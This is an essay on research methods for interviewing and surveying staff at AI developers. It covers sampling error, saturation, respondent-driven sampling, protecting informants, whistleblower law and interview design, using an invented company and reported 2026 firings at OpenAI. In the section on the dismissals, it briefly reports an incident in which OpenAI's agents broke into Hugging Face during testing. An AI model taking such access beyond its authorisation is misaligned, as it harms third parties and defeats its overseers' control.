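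The estimate from any single sample will be off by some amount. The usual 95 percent margin of error is 1.96 × √(Σ W²p(1 − p)/n), where W is a stratum's share of the staff, p is the share of the stratum that holds the view, n is the number of interviews in it, and Σ means adding up over the strata. With eight interviews per stratum, the margin is about 15 percentage points either way, though the formula is only an approximation for so few interviews. More than half of the variance comes from the product stratum, where eight engineers represent 900.

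| Division of the 40 interviews | Capabilities | Safety | Product | Infrastructure | Policy and leadership | Margin for the whole company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 15 points |
| Proportional to size | 12 | 2 | 18 | 6 | 2 | 12 points |
| Compromise | 10 | 8 | 14 | 5 | 3 | 13 points |

Proportional allocation gives the best company-wide figure of the three, but it puts only two safety staff in the sample. With two people, the result for safety staff can only be 0, 50 or 100 percent. If 60 percent of safety staff hold a view, there is a 16 percent chance that neither of the two sampled holds it. The compromise samples eight safety staff and reduces company-wide precision by only about one point.

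A researcher should oversample a small stratum if she wants to compare safety staff with product staff, or to hear about tests that only the safety team ran. There is little point if she only wants the percentage of all staff who hold a view, because safety staff are 5 percent of the company and their answers can change that figure by at most five points. Eight interviews are also too few to estimate the percentage within the safety team, since the margin of error for that group alone is about 34 points.

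Weighting works only for groups the sample contains. Applied to the three groups in the snowball sample, it would lower the expected figure from 46 to 23 percent only if the three product engineers, all found through the safety team's friends, were typical of the other 897. If 40 percent of engineers with such friends think the release was under-tested, the weighted figure will be about 38 percent. It is also very unstable, because a different answer from one of the three engineers would move it by 19 points.

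Mistakes about group sizes also affect the estimate. If the researcher wrongly believes that 200 of the product engineers work in safety, and weights the two groups accordingly, her estimate will average 27 percent instead of 22.

All of these margins are wide. Small calculates that a researcher needs 385 respondents from a very large population, or 278 from a population of 1,000, to get within five points. The same formula gives about 320 for the invented company. Almost nobody can conduct that many long interviews with an AI company's staff, and Small advises anyone who needs such a figure to run a survey.

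### The chance of missing a view

A researcher who wants to know which worries exist at a company, however few people hold them, may stop interviewing before she meets anyone with an important one. If a share p of the staff holds a view and she interviews n people at random, the chance that none of them holds it is (1 − p)ⁿ. If one person in ten holds the view, twelve interviews have a 28 percent chance of missing it. It takes 29 interviews to bring that chance below 5 percent, and 59 if only one person in twenty holds the view.

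*Supporting thinking on sample sizes for thematic analyses* (Fugard and Potts, 2015) presents a planning tool based on similar reasoning. One of its examples also comes to 29 participants, but from a different calculation. With 29 participants, a researcher has an 80 percent chance of hearing a theme at least twice if one person in ten would raise it. A second mention is useful in an investigation because a claim that only one person makes may be a misunderstanding.

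Far fewer than one employee in ten may know the most important facts. Suppose 30 infrastructure engineers, 1.5 percent of the staff, know that the safety tests ran on an outdated version of the model. Twelve random interviews across the company would miss all of them 83 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for 12 random interviews within infrastructure. These figures assume that everyone who knows about the problem will mention it. If only half would, the chance that the 12 infrastructure interviews miss it rises to 54 percent.

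van Rijnsoever (2017), in *(I Can’t Get No) Saturation*, simulated interview studies of many invented populations. The sample needed to hear every theme depended more on how likely an average theme was to come up than on how many themes there were. Choosing people who would add something new was much more efficient than drawing names at random. A real researcher has to guess who those people are, and someone's function is usually her best clue.

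### Saturation

Most interviewers calculate none of this and stop at saturation, the point at which further interviews bring no new themes. In *How Many Interviews Are Enough?*, Guest, Bunce and Johnson (2006) tested how soon this happens, using 60 interviews with women at high risk of HIV in Ghana and Nigeria. They sorted the women's statements under codes, or labels for particular ideas, and counted new codes after every six interviews. The 30 Ghanaian interviews produced 109 codes, of which 80 appeared in the first six interviews and 100 in the first 12. The 30 Nigerian interviews added only five more.

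Many researchers have cited this result as showing that 12 interviews are enough, although 12 interviews have a 28 percent chance of missing a view held by one person in ten. The result doesn't contradict that figure, because 12 interviews reveal common ideas more reliably than rare ones. After 12 interviews, Guest and colleagues had found 97 percent of the codes that turned out to be most frequent, but only 82 percent of the least frequent. They could also count only codes that someone mentioned in the 60 interviews. If one woman in a hundred held a view that none of the 60 raised, the total would not include it.

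The women also had more in common than the staff of an AI company do. Guest and colleagues warn that 12 interviews will probably not be enough for a mixed group or a vague subject, and they suggest 12 per group when comparing groups. Comparing the invented company's five functions would therefore take 60 interviews. Even in their own study, two of the late codes came from students who did sex work but didn't call it that.

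Judging by later studies, 12 interviews looks like a reasonable minimum for simple themes in a uniform group. *To saturate or not to saturate?*, by Braun and Clarke, summarises several of these studies. Hennink and colleagues had found the range of common issues after nine of their 25 interviews, but they needed 16 to 24 to fully understand some of the rarer and more abstract ones, and never fully understood others. Hagaman and Wutich needed 16 interviews or fewer to find the common themes at a single site, but 20 to 40 for themes that ran across four sites. A 2026 guide for medical educators, *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, puts saturation at around 12 to 20 interviews for fairly similar people. Interviews at one company might therefore soon stop producing new points about a missed deadline, but it could take twice as many to understand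 what staff consider adequate testing.

*Characterising and justifying sample size sufficiency in interview-based studies* describes a stopping rule proposed by Francis and colleagues. The researcher sets the size of a first batch in advance, say ten interviews, and then continues until three in a row add nothing new. The rule prevents her from stopping just because she is tired. But three interviews in a row will miss a view held by one in ten people 73 percent of the time, so meeting the rule is weak evidence that no such view remains.

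Snowball samples reach saturation early because the people in them often already talk to each other. If the 12 safety staff attend the same meetings and discuss the same worries over lunch, the last few will repeat what the first few said. The researcher will then have heard what this circle thinks, but not what infrastructure staff would tell her.

Braun and Clarke reject the idea for their own method, reflexive thematic analysis. They argue that studies like Guest's treat themes as if they already exist in the transcripts and only need to be found. In their view, researchers produce themes by interpreting what people said, so new themes are always possible and nobody can know the right number of interviews in advance. They complain that one article wrongly cites them as recommending at least 12 interviews to reach saturation. In *(Mis)conceptualising themes, thematic analysis, and other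 problems*, Braun and Clarke (2016) objected to Fugard and Potts' tool on similar grounds, arguing that its quantitative logic doesn't suit exploratory research.

Their objection is persuasive for a question such as what "safe enough" means to people at a company, because two analysts could reasonably draw different themes from the same transcript. It is much weaker for the question of whether anyone knows that the tests ran on the wrong model. The answer doesn't depend on interpretation, and if 30 engineers know and a researcher interviews none of them, she will miss it however well she reads her transcripts.

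*Sample Size in Qualitative Interview Studies* (2016) proposes replacing saturation with "information power", the idea that a study needs fewer participants when each one holds more relevant information. A study can be smaller if its aim is narrow, its participants have specific knowledge of the subject, it builds on established theory, the interviews go well, and it analyses individual cases in depth instead of comparing many. By this standard, five testers may be plenty for a study of how one cyberattack test went, while 40 staff may be too few for a study of a company's attitude to risk. The idea helps researchers plan a study, but it doesn't give a number that a reader could check.

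Published studies are no guide to how many interviews to do, either. *How many interviews do I need?* examined 562 interview studies in six leading management journals from 2010 to 2019. The studies used between 2 and 682 interviews. Most gave no explicit reason for the number, and the number had little or no relation to the method.

### Finding out how instead of how many

Small thinks a researcher with 35 long interviews should stop trying to make them representative and should treat each one as a separate case, as a scientist treats each experiment in a series. The researcher then uses each interview to decide whom to interview next and what to ask.

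At the invented company, the researcher might begin with a tester who says her team ran out of time because managers gave its computing power to a product launch. The researcher then looks for another team that lost computing power and checks whether it also ran out of time, which Small calls literal replication. Next, the researcher looks for a team that kept its computing power, which should have finished testing on time if the explanation is right (theoretical replication). If that team also ran out of time, the explanation needs revising. The researcher continues until new cases stop changing the explanation.

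Such a study can support the claim that testing suffers when a launch competes for the same computers, but it can't show that 22 percent of staff think testing was inadequate. Small says his imagined student should not report percentages of this kind. He also distinguishes good hypotheses from bad ones. A bad one would be "Testing at AI companies is rushed", which generalises from one company without any reason to expect the same elsewhere. "When a launch and a test need the same computers, whether the test finishes depends on who controls the allocation" is better because it gives a reason, and another researcher can check it at a different company.

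The 12-interview result doesn't fit well with this way of working. Guest and colleagues asked every woman the same main questions in the same order, and they point out that new questions would keep producing new answers, so the point of saturation would keep shifting. A researcher using Small's method changes her questions after every interview. She can still reach a point where she learns nothing more about the explanation from new cases, but she can't cite the experiment in Ghana and Nigeria to justify stopping at 12.

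### Respondent-driven sampling

*Respondent-Driven Sampling* (Heckathorn 1997) proposes a method meant to keep the reach of a snowball sample while reducing its bias. Heckathorn designed it for "hidden" populations, which have no sampling frame and whose members may face a threat if they publicly acknowledge belonging. Researchers have since used it to study drug users and sex workers, among others. Critics on an AI company's staff fit Heckathorn's description better than the staff as a whole, because people usually don't hide that they work there but may well hide a belief that the company cut corners on safety.

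The researcher starts with a few participants, called seeds, and gives each a small number of coupons to pass on to others in the target population. A later paper, also called *Respondent Driven Sampling*, gives the usual number as three. The limit stops a seed with many friends from filling the sample with them. Participants receive one payment for the interview and another for each person they recruit, and the recruits get coupons in turn. Because participants pass on the coupons themselves, they never have to give the researcher a colleague's name.

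Heckathorn relied on long chains to remove the influence of the seeds. If each recruit's characteristics depend only on those of the person who passed on the coupon, the make-up of the sample should settle down whoever the seeds were. According to *Measuring transnational social fields through binational link-tracing sampling*, this takes about four waves. By the fourth wave, a seed would lead to 120 more people if every coupon were used, but only four if each person recruited one other.

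The estimates also need weights, because coupons reach well-connected people more easily. The standard method weights each person by one divided by their number of contacts in the population. Suppose 20 employees take part. Twelve have 30 contacts each at the company, and six of these think the release was under-tested. The other eight have ten contacts each, and one of them thinks so. The raw figure is 7 out of 20, or 35 percent. The weighted figure is (6/30 + 1/10) ÷ (12/30 + 8/10), or 25 percent.

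This works only if relationships run both ways, chains can reach every part of the population, people pass coupons to a more or less random selection of their contacts, and they know how many contacts they have. All of these assumptions would be hard to meet at AI companies. Hundreds of engineers know the chief executive, who could not name most of them. Staff on a confidential project may have few contacts outside it. An employee who worries about her job will give a coupon to the colleague she trusts most, who probably shares her opinions, and weights based on the number of contacts do not correct for that.

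The number of contacts is hard to measure accurately. *Unweighted regression models perform better than weighted regression techniques for respondent-driven sampling* gives the example of asking drug users how many other people who inject drugs in their city they spend time with. Staff could answer a similar question about colleagues they had spoken to in the past month, but Bernard and colleagues found that people report their own communication inaccurately. Weights also made some analyses worse in the simulations in the respondent-driven sampling paper.

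Payment is another difficulty. Fifty dollars may persuade someone on a low income to recruit an acquaintance, but it is unlikely to motivate a researcher with millions in company shares, and paying her to recruit colleagues could look like paying for leaks. The safety team is also small. A chain that has recruited 40 of the team's 100 members will soon run out of new ones. The standard calculation assumes a population so large that recruitment barely depletes it.

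The method is less precise than it seems, even for the populations it was meant for, and a margin of error calculated from 40 AI staff would be even less reliable. *Network Structure and Biased Variance Estimation in Respondent Driven Sampling* found that the usual estimates of sampling variance were too low, "massively so", which makes the confidence intervals too narrow.

The researcher at the invented company can still use the easier parts of this method. She can start with seeds in all five groups, limit each person to three introductions, and record which chain each participant came from. If the infrastructure chain keeps leading back to the safety team, she needs another way to reach infrastructure staff, perhaps through former employees. When she publishes, she can report how many people she reached through each chain and which groups she never reached, without giving a margin of error.

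## Reaching staff and protecting them

A researcher who contacts staff carelessly could get them fired. How she contacts them also affects who answers and what they can tell her.

### Four routes

| Route | Who gets in | Who stays out | What people can say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company-approved access | Staff whom managers put forward or assign to help outsiders | Critics whom managers pass over, and people on secret projects | Confidential details within limits the company sets, but little that would annoy a manager |
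| Personal networks | Friends and former colleagues of people the researcher knows | Staff with no link to that circle | Frank opinions, and confidential details at their own risk |
| Public recruitment | Anyone who sees the invitation and cares enough to answer | Contented or busy staff, and anyone who suspects a trap | Opinions and general experience, from people whose jobs are hard to confirm |
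| Former staff | People who have left, some of them after a dispute | People who signed restrictive exit agreements | Opinions about a past period, but still no trade secrets |

Outsiders can get the deepest access when the developer approves it. In October 2026, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, Anthropic announced that it would give staff of METR, the outside evaluator, "employee-like access" to its offices, hardware and internal tools. Anthropic said its employees should share information with METR, except for some categories such as model architectures. OpenAI ran a pilot with METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, but METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share. A tester can therefore tell METR things that never reach the public.

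Researchers can use personal contacts to learn about conversations that companies don't arrange. After an Anthropic researcher resigned publicly in September 2026, staff at several developers discussed the risks of AI in encrypted chats and at private dinners, according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). "It's what we've all been saying," one Anthropic employee wrote to colleagues. A researcher with a friend in that chat might learn a lot, but the employee's "all" could mean only the members of one worried group.

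Researchers can find informants with opposite biases by recruiting through more than one route. An employee whose manager approved the interview has a reason to play down a failed test, while someone who left in anger may exaggerate it.

### Why staff stay silent

A confidentiality agreement stops staff from revealing particular information, such as a test result, so it mostly keeps facts from a researcher. She also misses opinions when staff have signed a non-disparagement agreement, which stops them from criticising the company even if the criticism is true and reveals no secret.

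OpenAI's non-disparagement terms caused a public dispute in 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at the company, refused to sign a lifelong agreement although he risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity (shares he had already earned). *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In June of that year, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter complaining that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. They added that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, but many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. In older interviews, some former OpenAI employees may have avoided criticizing the company to protect their shares.

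Unvested equity has this effect even without a special clause, because employees who lose their jobs usually lose those shares too. The pressure is greatest on people with large recent grants, and it may ease after a vesting date.

Staff also fear that other companies won't hire them. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a Movchan Agency poll in which 82 percent of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42 percent named blacklisting in the industry and 40 percent named losing equity. The question covered concerns about safety, capability or accuracy, so the 82 percent is weaker evidence about safety than the title suggests. The poll also covered AI workers in general, who may differ from the staff of frontier developers.

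Staff who aren't afraid to speak may still stay silent out of loyalty. For example, an engineer who believes her company is the most careful one may withhold a true story because it would help a competitor.

### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three had spoken out before their dismissal. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy to be free to say so.

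On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began looking for the source and, according to Hindustan Times, suspected three of its safety researchers of passing information about its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research. Security officers asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI dismissed all three about a week later, on 1 October according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

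OpenAI says the three researchers violated clear policies on sensitive information and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a statement of 9 October in which the company said its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the three described in their open letter. According to KJZZ, OpenAI told NPR that they had broken its policies more than once. A spokeswoman said OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. The company has not said publicly what information they mishandled.

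The three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face. METR had hired Greenblatt to help with the investigation. Korbak says OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR but gave no details and put nothing in writing, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says he had permission to discuss a safety proposal with Greenblatt and had removed company secrets from it. Wang says OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email, and that she had asked the company to remove that access nearly a year earlier. The spokeswoman said the access itself was not a problem.

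Critics see the dismissals as a warning to other staff. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch and two co-authors (2026) accuse OpenAI of policing its safety staff but not its own behaviour. Koch works for the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which campaigns for people in the dismissed employees' position, so he is not a neutral observer. On 29 October, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI to explain by 13 November what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissing them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

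The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI has not published what it found, and the messages no longer exist, so the three can't use them to show what they wrote. Both accounts could be partly true, because someone can break a rule about approved channels without leaking a secret. Something similar happened in April 2024, when OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to Free Press Journal.

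Other staff can't tell who is right either, so they have to guess what is safe. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties. He has a stake in the dispute and may be hearing mostly from friends, but a researcher who approaches OpenAI staff should expect more refusals than before.

### Which way the answers lean

In *Organizational Silence* (2000), Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken argued that employees keep quiet partly out of fear and partly because they believe speaking up changes nothing, and that managers who dislike bad news strengthen this belief. Constantin describes a possible example from the House Democrats' letter. Citing The New York Times, the lawmakers wrote that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The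 executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Colleagues who heard about that reply might well keep quiet about their own concerns.

In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran used the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure. For example, an engineer who privately thinks a launch is reckless might tell an interviewer that it's fine. The researcher then records a wrong answer instead of the missing one that silence would leave.

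Kuran also explained why dissent can appear suddenly. People differ in how many others must speak out before they will. Suppose ten engineers all privately oppose a launch. One will object alone, a second will object once one person has, a third once two have, and so on until all ten have objected. If the second engineer instead waits for two others to object, only the first will object, even though all ten still oppose the launch. A key informant at that company would probably report that hardly anyone opposes it.

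Staff's answers will usually lean towards the company's public position when a manager might learn them. Someone on a worried safety team who thinks the danger is exaggerated may also hide that view from her colleagues, or from an interviewer known to favour a slowdown.

Anonymity reduces both kinds of pressure, but it doesn't make contented people answer. At the invented company, about 440 of the 2,000 staff, or 22 percent, think the last release was under-tested. If everyone answers a company survey but half of these critics hide their view, only 11 percent of the answers will be critical. If a whistleblowers' group then runs an anonymous survey in which nobody hides anything, but 15 percent of the critics answer and only 5 percent of everyone else, 66 of the 144 answers will be critical. That is 46 percent, about twice the true share.

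### Whom the law lets staff tell

Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report to an authority or to their employer, so they may not protect an employee who talks to a researcher.

California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers to retaliate against "covered employees" for certain disclosures. The governor approved it on 29 September 2025, according to LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* lists the permitted recipients as the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, and another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. It does not list researchers, journalists or outside auditors.

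According to the copy on FindLaw, the employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information reveals either a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the rules that SB 53 imposes on developers. The definition of catastrophic risk in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* requires a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage. A tester who only thinks her team needed another week would probably not qualify.

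Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. SB 53 protects other employees only when they report violations of the law itself, and the line between the two groups is unclear. A product engineer who finds and reports a danger may therefore be less protected than a safety researcher who reports the same thing. Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on any investigation, according to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*.

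In the European Union, a 2019 directive protects workers, contractors and former staff who report breaches of certain EU laws, and the AI Act extends that protection to people who report breaches of the Act. They can report inside the company or to a competent authority. The directive protects public disclosure only in limited circumstances, for instance if an earlier report led to no proper action or the danger to the public is imminent. A confidential interview about how long testing took is unlikely to meet those conditions.

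The United States has no federal whistleblower law written for AI companies' staff. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 and tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026. It was still pending in early November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Grassley and Senator Chris Coons have also proposed adding nearly identical protections to the annual defence bill, as Sayidali and colleagues note. Congress was close to releasing the final version of that bill in early December, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*.

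Senator Grassley's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would protect more people than SB 53 does, including contractors and former staff, and would cover dangers below the California law's threshold. It would also forbid blacklisting workers, even after they leave. The bill names regulators, the Attorney General, law enforcement and Congress as recipients of protected reports. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* also lists supervisors and internal investigators. Even if the bill passes, it would not protect staff for what they tell an academic interviewer.

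Company policies don't fill the gap. OpenAI (2026) published a policy in January that forbids retaliation against employees who raise concerns and recognises their right to report to government agencies. Current and former employees still can't reveal trade secrets except in such protected disclosures. US labour law protects some employees who act together over pay and working conditions, sometimes even when they speak to outsiders, but it probably wouldn't cover most interviews about a model's test results.

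### An anonymous survey of six developers

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) is surveying staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. According to AIWI, an ethics board at Coventry University approved the survey's structure and questions. The core survey takes five minutes, and an extended part takes another ten. AIWI asks whether staff know of concerns that someone could raise, what stops people from speaking up, which channels exist for doing so, and how companies evaluate concerns.

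Every question is optional, including the one about the respondent's employer. AIWI stores any contact details separately from the answers and tells people to use a personal device and network. These precautions should encourage frightened staff to take part. But letting people leave out their employer also makes the results harder to interpret, because those who do may have the most to report, and any figure for a single company would miss them.

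AIWI doesn't know who is answering, so it uses four checks to remove impostors.

| Check | What it can catch | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Entry points linked to particular recruitment efforts | Outsiders who find the survey by chance | An employee can forward a link to anyone |
| Monitoring of completion metadata and movement between pages | Automated or careless responses | A nervous employee may also move back and forth |
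| Trivial questions that only insiders should be able to answer | Outsiders who know little about the companies | Former staff may pass, and new staff may fail |
| A scan for conflicting answers | Careless impostors | An employee who disguises her team or start date may look like an impostor |

Suppose 100 people respond and 20 of them are impostors. If the checks pass 90 percent of real staff and 20 percent of impostors, 72 staff and four impostors remain, and the share of impostors falls from 20 to about 5 percent. But the checks also remove eight real staff. If those eight disguised their details because they had the most to fear, losing their answers could make the results less accurate, even with fewer impostors.

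Taken literally, AIWI's privacy promise conflicts with its second check. AIWI promises "No IP tracking, no cookies, no metadata collection", but further down the same page it says it monitors "metadata on survey completion and inconsistent navigation patterns". Perhaps the promise refers only to data about someone's device or network, and the monitoring only to how long they spent on each page and in what order they opened the pages.

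Timing data can still help identify someone. Suppose AIWI gives 12 people at a dinner the same recruitment link, and a response from that link arrives at 11:40 p.m. If the respondent used a work laptop, her employer's network log may show a visit to the survey then. Anyone with both records could match her to her answers. AIWI could resolve the conflict by listing exactly what it records, discarding clock times, and deleting the rest once it has checked the responses.

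AIWI also offers interviews over Proton Meet, an encrypted video service that requires no account. It suggests that Gmail users hide their email address by adding "+survey" to their user name, but this leaves the original address visible. A Google DeepMind employee who did this would also be using her employer's mail service. AIWI also suggests Apple's Hide My Email, which creates a random address and is much safer.

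AIWI has promised a report on the survey but does not appear to have published one as of early December 2026. When it does, how many responses each check removed will matter almost as much as the answers. Volunteers who respond to a whistleblowers' group can explain what stops people from speaking up, but their answers can't show what share of staff has a concern.

Splitting the work between two organisations would allow stronger checks. A university office could confirm on a video call that someone has a staff badge, then let her draw a single-use code from a shuffled batch without recording which one she took. She would enter the code in a survey run by the other organisation, so neither would hold both her name and her answers. Some staff would still refuse to show a stranger their badge, which would reduce the number of responses.

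### Working rules

Before an interview, the researcher should explain who will see her notes, what she may publish, and how long the participant has to withdraw. She should also say that whistleblower law probably doesn't protect the conversation and that a court could order her to hand over her notes. A signed consent form creates a record linking the participant to the study, so the researcher can ask her ethics board to accept spoken consent instead. Before publication, she and the participant should agree on the exact quotation and job description, because people often judge the risk differently once they see the words.

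Work email, office chat and company phones are unsuitable for unapproved contact. A personal phone is better, though the October dismissals show that an employer may ask to see it. Disappearing messages limit what an investigator can read, but they also leave an employee without a record she could use to defend herself, and Balesni and Korbak say OpenAI's leaders cited the use of such messages as a reason for the dismissals. The participant should decide whether to use them. If the company has approved the contact, keeping to the approved channel and having the limits in writing is safer. The researcher should also avoid asking for secrets she doesn't need. For example, she can find out whether testers had enough time without learning how the model works.

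The researcher should use code names in her notes and store the key, encrypted, somewhere else. Before she uploads recordings to an AI transcription service, she should find out who runs it, since she could be sending an OpenAI employee's interview to OpenAI. She should delete the recordings once she has checked the transcripts.

She also has to consider how details can identify someone in combination. Suppose she quotes "a cyberattack tester at the company, who has worked there for more than four years". Hundreds of the company's 2,000 staff have been there that long, but only one of its nine cyberattack testers has, so colleagues would recognise the tester. If she wrote "a safety employee at a frontier developer" instead, the description would fit hundreds of people.

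Researchers commonly avoid publishing results for groups of fewer than five. They should also count everyone at the company who fits a group's description, because the six people in a sample may be the only six there are. If all six say testing was rushed, readers know what each of them said. Readers can also work out a person's answer by comparing tables. If one table shows that five of eight safety staff were worried, and another shows that four of the seven non-managers of those eight were, anyone can tell that the manager was worried.

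Sometimes the information itself identifies its source. If only two engineers know that a test crashed twice, describing the one who mentioned it by a vague job title won't protect him. The researcher may have to leave out the crashes until she finds a log or another source that the company can't trace back to him.

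## Interviewing technical staff

People who agree to an interview rarely give more than an hour. Field and colleagues interviewed each participant for 40 to 60 minutes. An interviewer who spends half of that time on general opinions may never learn what the person did or saw.

### An interview guide

A guide is the list of questions an interviewer works from. This one would suit a tester at the invented company with 2,000 staff.

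| Stage | Minutes | Question | What the researcher learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own work | 5 | "What have you worked on in the past three months?" | How close the tester was to the events, and which words she uses for them |
| A recent case | 25 | "Take the last model you tested before a release. What happened, from the first day to the launch decision?" | Dates, names and documents to check |
| Practice | 10 | "How did that compare with the two launches before it?" | Whether the case was typical |
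| Belief | 10 | "On launch day, did you think the tests had covered the most dangerous uses? Do you think so now?" | Her judgement, and whether it has changed |
| Probability | 5 | "How likely is it that, within six months of release, an outsider publishes a way around the safeguard you tested?" | A forecast with a date, on a subject she knows |
| Closing | 5 | "Who would disagree with what you've told me?" | Whom to interview next |

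The order matters because a tester who starts by calling the testing inadequate will tend to pick stories that support that verdict. If she tells the story first, the interviewer can ask which part of it her verdict is based on. The interviewer waits until near the end to ask for a probability because the earlier answers show which events the tester can sensibly forecast.

The second stage borrows from the critical incident technique, which the psychologist John Flanagan developed during the Second World War to find out what makes a pilot effective. He asked combat veterans about things they had seen people do. In *The critical incident technique* (1954), he defined an incident as an observable activity complete enough in itself to support conclusions about the person doing it. An incident is critical if it made a difference to the result, so it doesn't have to be an emergency.

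*Using the Enhanced Critical Incident Technique in Counselling Psychology Research*, by Butterfield, Borgen and colleagues, lists the five steps of Flanagan's critical incident technique. The researcher decides what the activity is meant to achieve, specifies what counts as an incident, collects incidents, analyses them and reports the findings. Pre-release testing, for example, is meant to find dangerous abilities before the public gets the model, so an incident could be any test in the past year that the participant personally ran and that clearly helped or hindered that aim. "The test crashed on Tuesday, and on Thursday my manager told me to report the nine hours we had" describes such an incident, while "We had concerns about the process" is too vague to count.

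Even a concrete story includes some interpretation. *The Critical Incident Technique in Job Behavior Research* recommends the technique partly because it captures how employees interpret their workplaces. The interviewer can separate what happened from how the employee interpreted it, for example by asking a tester what a manager said and then what the tester thought he meant.

People remember dramatic incidents best, so ten stories about crashed tests show how tests fail but not how often. Interviewers can reduce this bias by asking about the latest launch instead of the worst one, and by asking for an example of a test that went to plan.

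Before their interviews for *The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of risks in AI products that act on a user's behalf, IBM developers filled out a questionnaire about their product and chose one risk they had tried to reduce. They put it at the centre of a diagram and worked through its causes, its consequences and the controls on each. It would be hard to complete such a diagram with slogans. But the exercise leaves out risks that nobody had tried to reduce, so an interviewer studying a launch should also ask which risks staff knew about but did nothing to reduce.

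Trying out the interview guide on a few people shows which questions they misunderstand. For *When technology is not enough* (2025), a study of cybersecurity culture in an industrial organisation, the project team held two mock interviews, each with one interviewer and one scribe, and then revised the questions. A scribe lets the interviewer listen properly, but a nervous participant may prefer to talk to one person.

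### Three poor questions

It's better to ask staff "When did a safety test last change a release, and what changed?" than "Does your company take safety seriously?", which sounds like a test of loyalty and lets almost anyone answer yes. Asking about a release gets at a specific event instead of an opinion, and the event has a date and probably left a record. If the participant can't think of one, that is only weak evidence against the company, because she may be new or the recent tests may have found nothing alarming.

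An interviewer who asks "Was the testing rushed and inadequate?" is asking two questions at once and encouraging a yes. A team with good software can test quickly and well, and a slow test can still miss everything important. The interviewer could instead ask, "How many days did you plan for the test, how many did you get, and what did you leave out?" Every tester can answer in the same units, and the researcher can judge whether the testing was rushed.

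Interviewers should ask staff about what they have done, with questions such as "The last time you disagreed with a release decision, whom did you tell, if anyone?" The words "if anyone" make it easier to admit to having told nobody. When asked a hypothetical question such as "Would you speak up if you thought a launch was dangerous?", people may describe the person they would like to be. Even when asked about the past, some people will remember themselves as braver than they were, so the interviewer should also ask who else was there.

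### What "safety" means to the person answering

Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, studied people who build software on models that others have trained. After three pilot interviews, they interviewed 18 developers and analysed 16 of the interviews, excluding two that produced nothing useful. They asked an open question about the developers' views on AI safety without defining the term.

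One developer took safety to mean that a model's answers shouldn't be offensive or break local laws. Another listed jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), data theft, serious bugs in code copied from a model, racist output, and hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact). A third thought mainly of privacy and hallucination.

The first version of the paper presented these as "AI safety" concerns. In a revised version, Gao and colleagues write about "AI failures" instead, because participants had interpreted the broad term as concrete technical faults. They also surveyed 86 practitioners, who rated specific failures and so didn't have to decide what "AI safety" meant. Researchers studying frontier developers could likewise use interviews to learn what people mean, then a survey to count how many hold each view.

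However, the interviewer influenced this result by steering participants back to technical failures when they brought up carbon emissions or a superintelligence replacing humans. The study therefore can't show how much the developers worry about these issues. At a frontier developer, the same steering would exclude what some safety researchers mean by "safety".

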